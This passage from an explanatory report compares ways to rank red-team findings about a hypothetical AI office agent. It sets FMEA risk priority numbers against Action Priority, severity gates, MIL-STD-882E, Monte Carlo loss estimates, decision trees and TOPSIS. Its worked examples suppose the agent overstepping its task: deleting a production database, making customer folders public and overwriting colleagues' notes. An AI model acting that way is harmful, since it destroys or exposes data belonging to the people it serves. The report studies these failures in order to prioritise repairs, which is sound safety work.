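However, 94 runs were at level 0 and 79 at level 4, so the models mostly had to tell harmless runs from those that affected other people. Only four runs were at the top two levels, and all three models rated every level 6 run as level 4. No people rated the runs, so the study doesn't show whether members of a human red team would agree with the models or with each other.

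Raters can also give the same ratings on a scale that misses important differences. On this scale, the deleted database and the wrong invitation would both be level 4, because both affect other people.

*AgentBoundary* (2026) compared people with an AI judge, using a scale from 0 to 3 for the risk of an agent's tool calls. It reports 96.7 percent agreement but counts scores one point apart as agreeing. By that rule, two raters choosing scores at random would agree 62.5 percent of the time. In *CAPSafe* (2026), two models rated hazards for robots and other embodied agents from 1 to 10, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94. People agreed with the resulting order in 28 of 30 pairs. The two hazards in each pair came from different severity levels, so the test left out the closest comparisons.

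People agree fairly well on simpler verdicts. For *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators sorted 216 agent runs into safe, unsafe and failed, and agreed on 210. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts did a similar task for phone-using agents, with a 95 percent interval for kappa of 0.69 to 0.85. These results are somewhat reassuring for a team that needs only a list of unsafe runs, but ranking failures requires finer distinctions.

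Results for graded ratings of text are mixed. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), AI judges and people gave exactly the same severity score on a scale of 1 to 5 in about 85 percent of cases, at least as often as people agreed with one another. In *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), two AI judges rated errors on a nine-level scale, and their agreement, measured by kappa, fell below the usual target of 0.6, partly because they disagreed about long, hedged answers.

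Raters may also disagree about what counts as a failure. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two older chat models under attack. All eight agreed on 928 responses, but the remaining 112 included 39 of the 48 that a human annotator counted as harmful.

Agreement between the evaluators and the human annotator ranged from a kappa of 0.21 to 0.81. For one model, one evaluator counted 1.9 percent of attacks as successful and another counted 7.7 percent. Those rates would give the office agent occurrence ratings of 7 and 8. These two evaluators also disagreed about which model was more vulnerable, partly because one had no category for misinformation and flagged refusals that merely mentioned bombs. Wan and colleagues relied on a single annotator, so the human labels are only one possible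 standard.

### Anchors, independent ratings and ranges

Both hospital teams had written anchors and still disagreed. Examples of borderline cases may help more. In early pilots for *How2Everything* (2026), people looked for critical failures in step-by-step instructions, and their alpha was only 0.27. Many either flagged every departure from the reference answer or missed serious failures in fluent text. The researchers then added examples and improved the training. Individual annotators later agreed with the others 84.7 to 88.5 percent of the time, but these figures aren't corrected for chance, so they don't show how much the examples helped.

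Anchors should also describe the size of the harm. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), an agent scores 100 out of 100 if it "fully and unambiguously performed harmful behavior". Deleting one file and deleting a whole database could both meet that description. A red team could add its own findings to the anchors for the office agent, using the wrong invitation as the example for severity 3 and the deleted database as the example for severity 9.

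Rating independently before discussion reveals disagreements that a joint score would hide. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, had one hospital team score 30 chemotherapy failures both individually and through discussion. For almost three-fifths of the failures, the discussion score differed from the average of the individual ratings, and discussion put almost twice as many failures above the cut-off. Ashley and Armitage favour discussion because members can explain and resolve their differences, but their comparison doesn't show which scores were more accurate. A team can get both benefits by collecting individual ratings first, though it needs to set aside time for them. When members of one of Shebl's teams chose to rate on their own between meetings, only two of the seven sent in their scores.

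Teams often keep no record of how far raters disagreed before settling on a score. In *A technology-specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists rated each failure independently, and the team then agreed on a final score and applied a cut-off of 100. The team didn't formally record how far the physicists' ratings differed, so readers can't tell which failures near the cut-off were in dispute.

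Recording a range keeps that information. The table assumes that the office agent's raters differ by up to one point in either direction on every scale.

| Finding | RPN | Range of RPNs | Range of expected losses per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: deletes a production database | 72 | 24 to 150 | $10 to $3,000 |
| F2: reformats files outside the request | 72 | 56 to 180 | $2.50 to $100 |
| F3: invites the wrong colleague | 72 | 30 to 140 | $0.05 to $7 |
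| F4: overwrites a colleague's notes | 144 | 70 to 252 | $0.70 to $90 |
| F5: makes a customer folder public | 54 | 16 to 120 | $2 to $400 |

The RPN ranges all overlap, so a one-point disagreement could reverse the order of any pair. The expected-loss ranges separate only one pair, F1 and F3. These are the widest possible ranges, and errors on different scales would often cancel out. Still, a team that sees these ranges will be less inclined to argue over whether a failure scores 72 or 80.

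### Is the discussion worth more than the number?

Many users accept that the scores are unreliable but value FMEA for the discussion it prompts. In *Failure mode and effects analysis: views of hospital staff in the UK*, researchers interviewed 20 pharmacists and a nurse, who considered the method subjective but structured, and useful for bringing colleagues together. Shebl and colleagues also recommend mapping the process and discussing its failures, but warn that teams can become more interested in lowering the RPN than in protecting patients.

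The hospital study supports this only in part. The two teams agreed well on the process map, but their discussions led to different lists of failures and repairs. Only nine of the 65 recommendations came from both teams. The participants may have learned a lot from each other, but nobody measured whether patients were safer afterwards.

Discussion also takes a lot of time. Each of Shebl's teams spent about 42 working hours in meetings to analyse one process. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a recent six-month trial at a children's hospital, where staff proposed 19 analyses and completed eight. They dropped seven of the others because participants had no time.

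A red team with dozens of findings can't discuss each one at that length, but quick individual ratings can help it choose which ones to discuss. If all the ratings for a failure are within a point of each other, and no decision depends on that point, the team can move on. Larger gaps are worth discussing. Suppose one rater gives the wrong invitation a severity of 3 and another gives it a 7. They may discover that the first rated the typical case and the second a bad one. An average of 5 would describe neither case, so the team might do better to list them as two findings.

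## What can be used instead, and how does each alternative rank the same failures?

A team can replace the RPN with a method that uses only the order of the ratings, or with one that estimates dollars and probabilities. Methods based on order avoid the invalid arithmetic but don't show how large the differences between failures are. Estimates do, but they take more work. Most alternatives rank the deleted database (F1) first among the office agent's failures, while the RPN ranks the overwritten notes (F4) first. The rank of the public customer folder (F5), which is severe but rare, varies more among the alternatives.

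### The three-digit code

Wheeler combines the three ratings into a three-digit code instead of multiplying them. Severity is the first digit, occurrence the second and detection the third. He recommends five levels per scale, which gives each of the 125 possible combinations its own code, so two failures tie only if all three ratings match. With ten-point scales, a team can get the same effect by sorting a spreadsheet by severity, then occurrence, then detection.

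| Finding | Code |
|---|---|
| F1: deletes a production database | 942 |
| F5: makes a customer folder public | 923 |
| F4: overwrites a colleague's notes | 368 |
| F3: invites the wrong colleague | 346 |
| F2: reformats files outside the request | 189 |

Relabelling a scale can't change this order, because sorting doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between ratings. But any difference in severity outweighs everything else. One of Wheeler's readers asked whether 799 or 811 is the higher risk. Sorting by the code puts 811 first, but on the office agent's scales a failure coded 811 would cost about $1 per task and one coded 799 about $28,000. F2 comes last for the same reason, although its expected loss is 15 times that of F3.

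The code is also sensitive to disagreement about severity. If one rater gave F3 a severity of 4 instead of 3, F3 would move above F4, even though F4 reaches users about 13 times as often.

### Action Priority

Action Priority, which the American and German car industries adopted in 2019, uses a table to assign each combination of the three ratings a High, Medium or Low priority. Severity has the most influence on the result and detection the least. A High result requires either an improvement or a written justification for not making one. A Medium result should have one or the other, and action on a Low result is optional.

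Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, condenses the multi-page table into a single grid. This is the part for severities of 9 and 10:

| Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 6–7 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
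| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

A failure with a severity of 2 or 3 can be rated Medium at most, and only if its occurrence rating is at least 8 and its detection rating is at least 5. A failure with a severity of 1 is always rated Low.

Under Action Priority, F1 (rated 9, 4 and 2) is High and the other four findings are Low. An RPN cut-off of 100 selects only F4 instead. Action Priority therefore corrects the RPN's worst mistake for the office agent, but it leaves F5 tied with the wrong invitation (F3), even though F3 costs a fiftieth as much as F5.

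The table can still rate rare catastrophes Low. Reliamag describes any severity of 9 or 10 as High regardless of the other ratings, but in Barsalou's grid, 18 of the 100 combinations of occurrence and detection at those severities are Low. They include every combination with an occurrence rating of 1, even if the failure would kill someone and nothing would catch it.

A one-point change in a rating can also skip a priority level. If F5's occurrence rating rose from 3 to 4, its priority would go from Low straight to High, which Cox's betweenness rule forbids in a risk matrix. F5 would also be High if its occurrence rating were based on the upper limit from 300 clean test runs, which gives a 6.

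The table was designed for the car industry's rating scales, so a team should check that its own ratings mean roughly the same thing. On Reliamag's car scale, F5's rate of one in 10,000 is closest to an occurrence rating of 3 rather than 2, but all five findings keep the same priority.

Barsalou compared Action Priority with the RPN on 10,000 simulated combinations of ratings. Action Priority rated 3,199 of them High, while 5,141 had an RPN of at least 100. A company that acted only on High failures would therefore have much less to do than one that acted on every RPN of at least 100. If it also acted on Medium failures, the workload would be about the same. The two methods also selected different failures. Of the High combinations, 249 had RPNs below 100, and 625 of the Low ones had RPNs of 100 or more.

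The simulation gave every rating the same frequency, which is rare in real lists. It also did not measure harm, so it shows how much work each rule creates but not which rule prevents more damage.

### Severity gates

A severity gate is a version of the severity floor described earlier that sends every severe failure to a person for review. In the gate Boston and colleagues designed, people review catastrophic and critical failures and periodically sample marginal ones, while software handles negligible ones.

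A gate at severity 9 would send F1 and F5 to people. It doesn't rank the failures within either group, so the team needs another method to choose between F1 and F5, or among the other three.

### Degree of control in place of probability

MIL-STD-882E has a separate method for software that also avoids probability and pairs severity with the degree of control the software has. The Department of Defense explains that nobody can reliably determine the chance that a single software function will fail, because most software is written for one application and has no failure history. The table describes the five control categories and gives a rough equivalent of each for an office agent.

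| Control category | What the software does | Office agent equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Acts with no possibility of safe intervention | Deletes files with no check |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Acts, but independent safeguards have time to intervene | Deletes files after an automated check |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | Requests a deletion that a person must approve, with other checks and a protected backup |
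| 4. Influential | Provides safety-related information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | Suggests files that someone could delete |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything related to safety | Chooses a font for a draft |

*MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012) breaks the method into four steps. The team starts with a known hazard, determines the software's control category, and combines that category with the hazard's severity to find a criticality index from 1 to 5. The index determines how much analysis and testing the software needs. Finally, the team uses the results of that work to reassess the risk or, if the work hasn't been done, takes the risk level from the index, which ranges from High for index 1 to Low for index 4.

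F1 and F5 are critical under the standard's dollar limits. If independent checks have time to stop them, they are in category 2 with an index of 2, and the team must analyse the requirements, architecture and design and run in-depth safety tests. If an administrator switches off the check for F1, F1 moves to category 1 with an index of 1, and the team must also analyse the code. The other three findings are negligible in severity and have an index of 4, so they need only safety testing.

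The Department of Defense states that this grid "is not an assessment of risk". It shows a team where to look hardest, which is useful before testing has produced any failure rates. The grid's main reason for leaving out probability is weaker for a red team that already has findings, because the team can run an agent thousands of times and measure how often common failures occur. The reason still holds for rare failures.

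The categories fit agents only partly, because the standard describes software that controls hardware. An analysis of an agent's code also covers the tools and permissions around the AI model but not the behaviour the model learned in training. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024), a US Army briefing, lists the severity and control criteria among the parts that need adapting for AI. The standard's next edition, MIL-STD-882F, was due to cover AI.

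Newer schemes define control in terms closer to how people use agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An agent whose user is an approver meets part of the definition of category 3, because a person has to complete the command, but category 3 also requires several independent safeguards. Approval alone is a weak safeguard, since people stopped only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

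*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) rates uses of language models in engineering on a grid of four levels of autonomy and three levels of impact. It treats autonomy as a measure of how far a person can still correct the model, and leaves frequency of use out of the grid. The grid can help a company compare a writing assistant with a fully automated agent. It is less helpful for ranking findings about one agent, because if the agent always works at the same level of autonomy, the findings can differ only in impact.

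### Adding logarithmic ratings

The office agent's severity and occurrence ratings are logarithmic, with two points on either scale standing for a factor of ten, so adding them is valid. The sums are 13 for F1, 11 for F5, 9 for both F2 and F4, and 7 for F3.

Established safety methods also add logarithmic ratings. The UK Ministry of Defence describes a grid from the International Maritime Organization that adds a frequency index from 1 to 7 to a severity index from 1 to 4 and treats the total as the logarithm of the risk. Krisper explains that ISO 26262, a car safety standard, adds logarithmic ratings for severity, exposure to the dangerous situation, and controllability (how far someone can still prevent the harm). A total of 10 requires the strictest safety level, D, and each point less lowers the level by one, down to A at 7.

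Controllability is a useful model for detection, but the office agent's detection ratings are linear and have to be converted first. To match the other two scales, the new rating should also change by two points for every factor of ten:

new detection rating = 10 + 2 × log₁₀(share missed)

| Finding | S + O | Share missed | New detection rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1: deletes a production database | 13 | 20% | 9 | 22 |
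| F5: makes a customer folder public | 11 | 30% | 9 | 20 |
| F2: reformats files outside the request | 9 | 90% | 10 | 19 |
| F4: overwrites a colleague's notes | 9 | 80% | 10 | 19 |
| F3: invites the wrong colleague | 7 | 60% | 10 | 17 |

All the new detection ratings are 9 or 10, because even a control that misses 20 percent of failures cuts the loss by at most a factor of five. On the old scale, F2's detection rating was 4.5 times F1's, which helped make their RPNs equal. Much better controls get lower ratings on the new scale, with a 6 for one that misses 1 percent of failures and a 4 for one that misses 0.1 percent.

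A total of 17 stands for an expected loss of about $1 per task, and every two additional points multiply that loss by ten. The main drawback is rounding, which can put each rating off by half a point and a total off by 1.5. Totals three or more points apart are always in the right order if the estimates behind them are correct, but a gap of one or two points could be due to rounding. To use the scales properly, the team also has to estimate real rates and losses, and it could multiply those estimates directly instead.

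### Simulating the expected loss

Multiplying single estimates hides how uncertain they are. Krisper recommends giving each input a range and using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value at random from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show which losses are plausible and how likely each is.

For the office agent, suppose the team takes its earlier estimates as middle values and is 90 percent confident that each loss is right to within a factor of three. It knows the rates of common failures better than those of rare ones. It thinks the shares of F1 and F5 failures that are missed could be as low as half or as high as twice the estimates, and it ignores uncertainty in the missed shares of the other failures. If every input follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the team can calculate the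 ranges exactly, and a long simulation would give the same figures.

| Finding | Rate correct to within a factor of | Middle expected loss per task | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: deletes a production database | 3 | $200 | $36 to $1,100 |
| F5: makes a customer folder public | 10 | $30 | $2 to $420 |
| F2: reformats files outside the request | 1.2 | $9 | $3 to $27 |
| F4: overwrites a colleague's notes | 2 | $8 | $2 to $29 |
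| F3: invites the wrong colleague | 3 | $0.60 | $0.13 to $2.80 |

Combining the three lowest input values and then the three highest would give F1 a range of $11 to $3,600. The simulated range is narrower because independent inputs are rarely all extreme in the same direction.

The team can also count the draws in which one failure costs more than another. F1 costs more than F5 in about 84 percent of draws, so that order is fairly secure. F2 costs more than F4 in only about 55 percent, so the team has no good reason to rank either one higher.

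A simulation can also show the combined loss from all the failures, which a risk matrix can't do because it rates each one separately. The usual display is a loss exceedance curve, which gives the probability that total losses over a period will exceed each amount. The table gives three points on this curve for 10,000 tasks. It uses the original rates and losses without their ranges to keep the calculation simple.

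| Total loss over 10,000 tasks | No repairs | F1 repaired | F5 repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $1 million | 90% | 26% | 86% |
| More than $2 million | 67% | 4% | 59% |
| More than $3 million | 40% | 0.4% | 32% |

A company compares the curve with the losses it will accept. If it will tolerate at most a 5 percent chance of losing more than $2 million, repairing F1 meets that limit but repairing F5 does not.

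A common objection is that guessed inputs give false precision. One of Wheeler's readers, who proposed multiplying dollars by probabilities, conceded that exact quantification is "far easier in theory than in practice" and suggested calculating optimistic, likely and pessimistic results instead.

The objection applies at least as much to ratings. F5's occurrence rating of 2 covers rates from about one in 18,000 to one in 5,600, a much narrower range than the factor of ten in either direction that the team assumed for the simulation. A team that uncertain about the rate claims too much precision by assigning a 2.

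Still, a smooth curve looks equally convincing whether its inputs are measurements or guesses. The results also depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. F5's middle estimate is $30 per task, but a few extremely costly draws raise its average to about $110, and those draws depend on the part of the distribution that the team knows least about. If a rater is too optimistic about both the rate and the loss, the errors won't cancel out as the simulation assumes.

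A team can limit these problems by marking which inputs it measured, rounding the results heavily and checking which guesses change the ranking. The UK Ministry of Defence also warns that experts who know the risk matrix may choose estimates that keep a risk out of the categories managers examine. Raters could do the same with a dollar limit, so they should give their ranges before they see the result.

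### Decision trees

A decision tree is a series of questions that leads to a recommended action. One example from software security is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has its own version for government bodies and critical infrastructure. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), this version has four questions, such as whether an attacker could automate the attack, and the answers lead to one of four priority labels. FOSSA, a software company, lists the labels as Track, Track*, Attend and Act.

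The labels indicate how soon to act, and CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* explains that they vary with the user's role. A company that writes software has different decisions to make from one that coordinates warnings about it.

Questions about attackers don't suit an agent that deletes a database by accident, so a red team would have to write its own. A simple tree for the office agent could be:

1. Would one uncaught case cost at least $1 million? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
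2. Does the failure happen in at least one task in 1,000? If so, repair it now. If not, repair it before the next release.
3. Does an uncaught case happen in at least one task in 1,000? If so, repair it when time allows. If not, keep monitoring it.

The team would repair F1 now and F5 before the next release. F2 and F4 would wait until there was time, and F3 would need only monitoring. This matches the order by expected loss apart from one tie, but the questions were written with the answers already known, so the match isn't evidence that trees work well.

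Decision trees avoid arithmetic and make the reasons for a decision easy to follow, but they have sharp cutoffs. F1 happens in one task in 1,000, which is exactly at the cutoff, so a slightly lower estimate would postpone its repair. The yes-or-no answers still depend on the same uncertain rates and losses.

*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) reports that SSVC correlated only weakly with several other scores for software flaws, including CVSS. SSVC therefore prioritizes flaws differently from those scores, but the weak correlation doesn't show that its priorities are better.

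In a pilot test of SSVC, CERT/CC had each analyst record the branch they chose at every question. A red team could do the same to find out which question its members disagree about, since a single final score wouldn't show that.

### Fuzzy and multi-criteria scores

Fuzzy versions of the RPN let a failure belong partly to two levels, such as 70 percent "high" and 30 percent "moderate". Rules then combine the levels, for example by giving a high priority to any failure with high severity and moderate occurrence. The last step converts the result back into a number. With this approach, F5's priority would rise gradually as its occurrence rating went from 3 to 4, instead of jumping from Low to High.

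Multi-criteria methods replace the product of the ratings with another way of combining them. One of them, TOPSIS, ranks each failure by how close it is to the worst possible case and how far it is from the best. Barsalou cites a 2020 version of FMEA by Li and colleagues that combines TOPSIS with verbal ratings.

In a simple version of TOPSIS for the office agent, the best case has ratings of 1, 1 and 1, and the worst has 10, 10 and 10. The score is:

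distance from the best case / (distance from the best case + distance from the worst case)

F1's ratings are 9, 4 and 2. Its distance from the best case is √(8² + 3² + 1²), or 8.6, and its distance from the worst is √(1² + 6² + 8²), or 10.0, so its score is 0.46.

| Finding | Score with equal weights | Score with severity differences tripled |
|---|---|---|
| F1: deletes a production database | 0.46 | 0.70 |
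| F2: reformats files outside the request | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| F3: invites the wrong colleague | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| F4: overwrites a colleague's notes | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| F5: makes a customer folder public | 0.44 | 0.69 |

With equal weights, F2, the reformatted files, is the most urgent failure. Tripling the severity differences puts F1 and F5 in the top two places and F2 fourth. Neither version has any ties, but the weights largely determine the order, and the team can't work out from the ratings which weights to use. Calculating the distances also assumes that the gaps between ratings are equal, so the score has the same measurement problem as the RPN.

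Fuzzy methods add choices, such as the shape of each level and the rules for combining them. They can represent a rater's hesitation between two levels, but they can't correct a rate that the rater has misjudged. If F5's true rate is 100 times the estimate, more elaborate processing of its occurrence rating of 2 won't reveal the error.

### The rankings side by side

*Ties at the Top* (2026) proposes comparing scoring systems by using each to select the same fixed number of software flaws. It compares CVSS with a system that predicts attacks, checking which of the selected flaws later appear in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. It also examines how ties at the cut-off affect the selection.

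The table applies the idea to the office agent, with a budget for two complete repairs. An equals sign marks a tie. The third column compares how each method orders the ten pairs of findings with their order by expected loss, and the last column shows how much of the total expected loss the two repairs would remove.

| Method | Order | Pairs right, tied, wrong | Loss removed by two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
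| RPN | F4, F1 = F2 = F3, F5 | 2, 3, 5 | 3% to 84% |
| Three-digit code | F1, F5, F4, F3, F2 | 8, 0, 2 | 93% |
| Action Priority | F1, F2 = F3 = F4 = F5 | 4, 6, 0 | 81% to 93% |
| Severity gate at 9 | F1 = F5, F2 = F3 = F4 | 6, 4, 0 | 93% |
| MIL-STD-882E software index | F1 = F5, F2 = F3 = F4 | 6, 4, 0 | 93% |
| Sum of logarithmic ratings | F1, F5, F2 = F4, F3 | 9, 1, 0 | 93% |
| Expected loss | F1, F5, F2, F4, F3 | 10, 0, 0 | 93% |
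| Decision tree | F1, F5, F2 = F4, F3 | 9, 1, 0 | 93% |
| TOPSIS, equal weights | F2, F4, F1, F5, F3 | 6, 0, 4 | 7% |

Choosing repairs by RPN removes between 3 and 84 percent of the loss, because three findings tie for the second repair. The team removes most of the loss if it happens to choose F1 but almost none if it chooses F3.

Methods that put severity first do well here because the two most severe findings also have the two highest expected losses. If F5 happened in only one task in 10 million, its expected loss would be $0.03 per task, the lowest of the five. The three-digit code would still rank it second, and the severity gate and the software index would still tie it with F1.

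### What the repair costs

None of these rankings includes the cost of a repair. The Department of Defense tells teams to weigh the cost, feasibility and effectiveness of each possible measure, and it ranks the types of measure by effectiveness. Removing the hazard through design comes first, followed by reducing it through design, adding safety devices, adding warnings, and using procedures and training. The department says teams should avoid relying on procedures and training alone for critical or catastrophic hazards.

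For F5, the team could remove the agent's permission to make folders public, block the action for customer folders, alert an administrator, or tell the agent in its prompt not to do it. The prompt instruction is probably the easiest to add, but it shouldn't be the only protection because it is the measure most like a procedure.

To compare repairs, a team can divide the loss each one prevents by its cost. Suppose a $2,000 version history for shared notes cuts the loss from an uncaught case of F4 from $1,000 to $100. Over 10,000 tasks, it saves $72,000, or $36 per dollar spent. With the repair costs assumed earlier, repairing F5 saves $30 per dollar and repairing F1 saves only $1.33, so repairing F4 gives the best return, although F4 ranks fourth by expected loss.

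Ranking repairs by return per dollar can lead to the wrong choice when a repair is all or nothing. If the team has exactly $1.5 million, repairing F1 would use all of it and prevent $2 million in losses, a net gain of $500,000. Repairing F5 and F4 instead would cost $12,000 and prevent $372,000 in losses, a net gain of $360,000. The team would do better to repair F1, despite its much lower return per dollar, so it should compare the combinations of repairs it can afford instead of working down a list.
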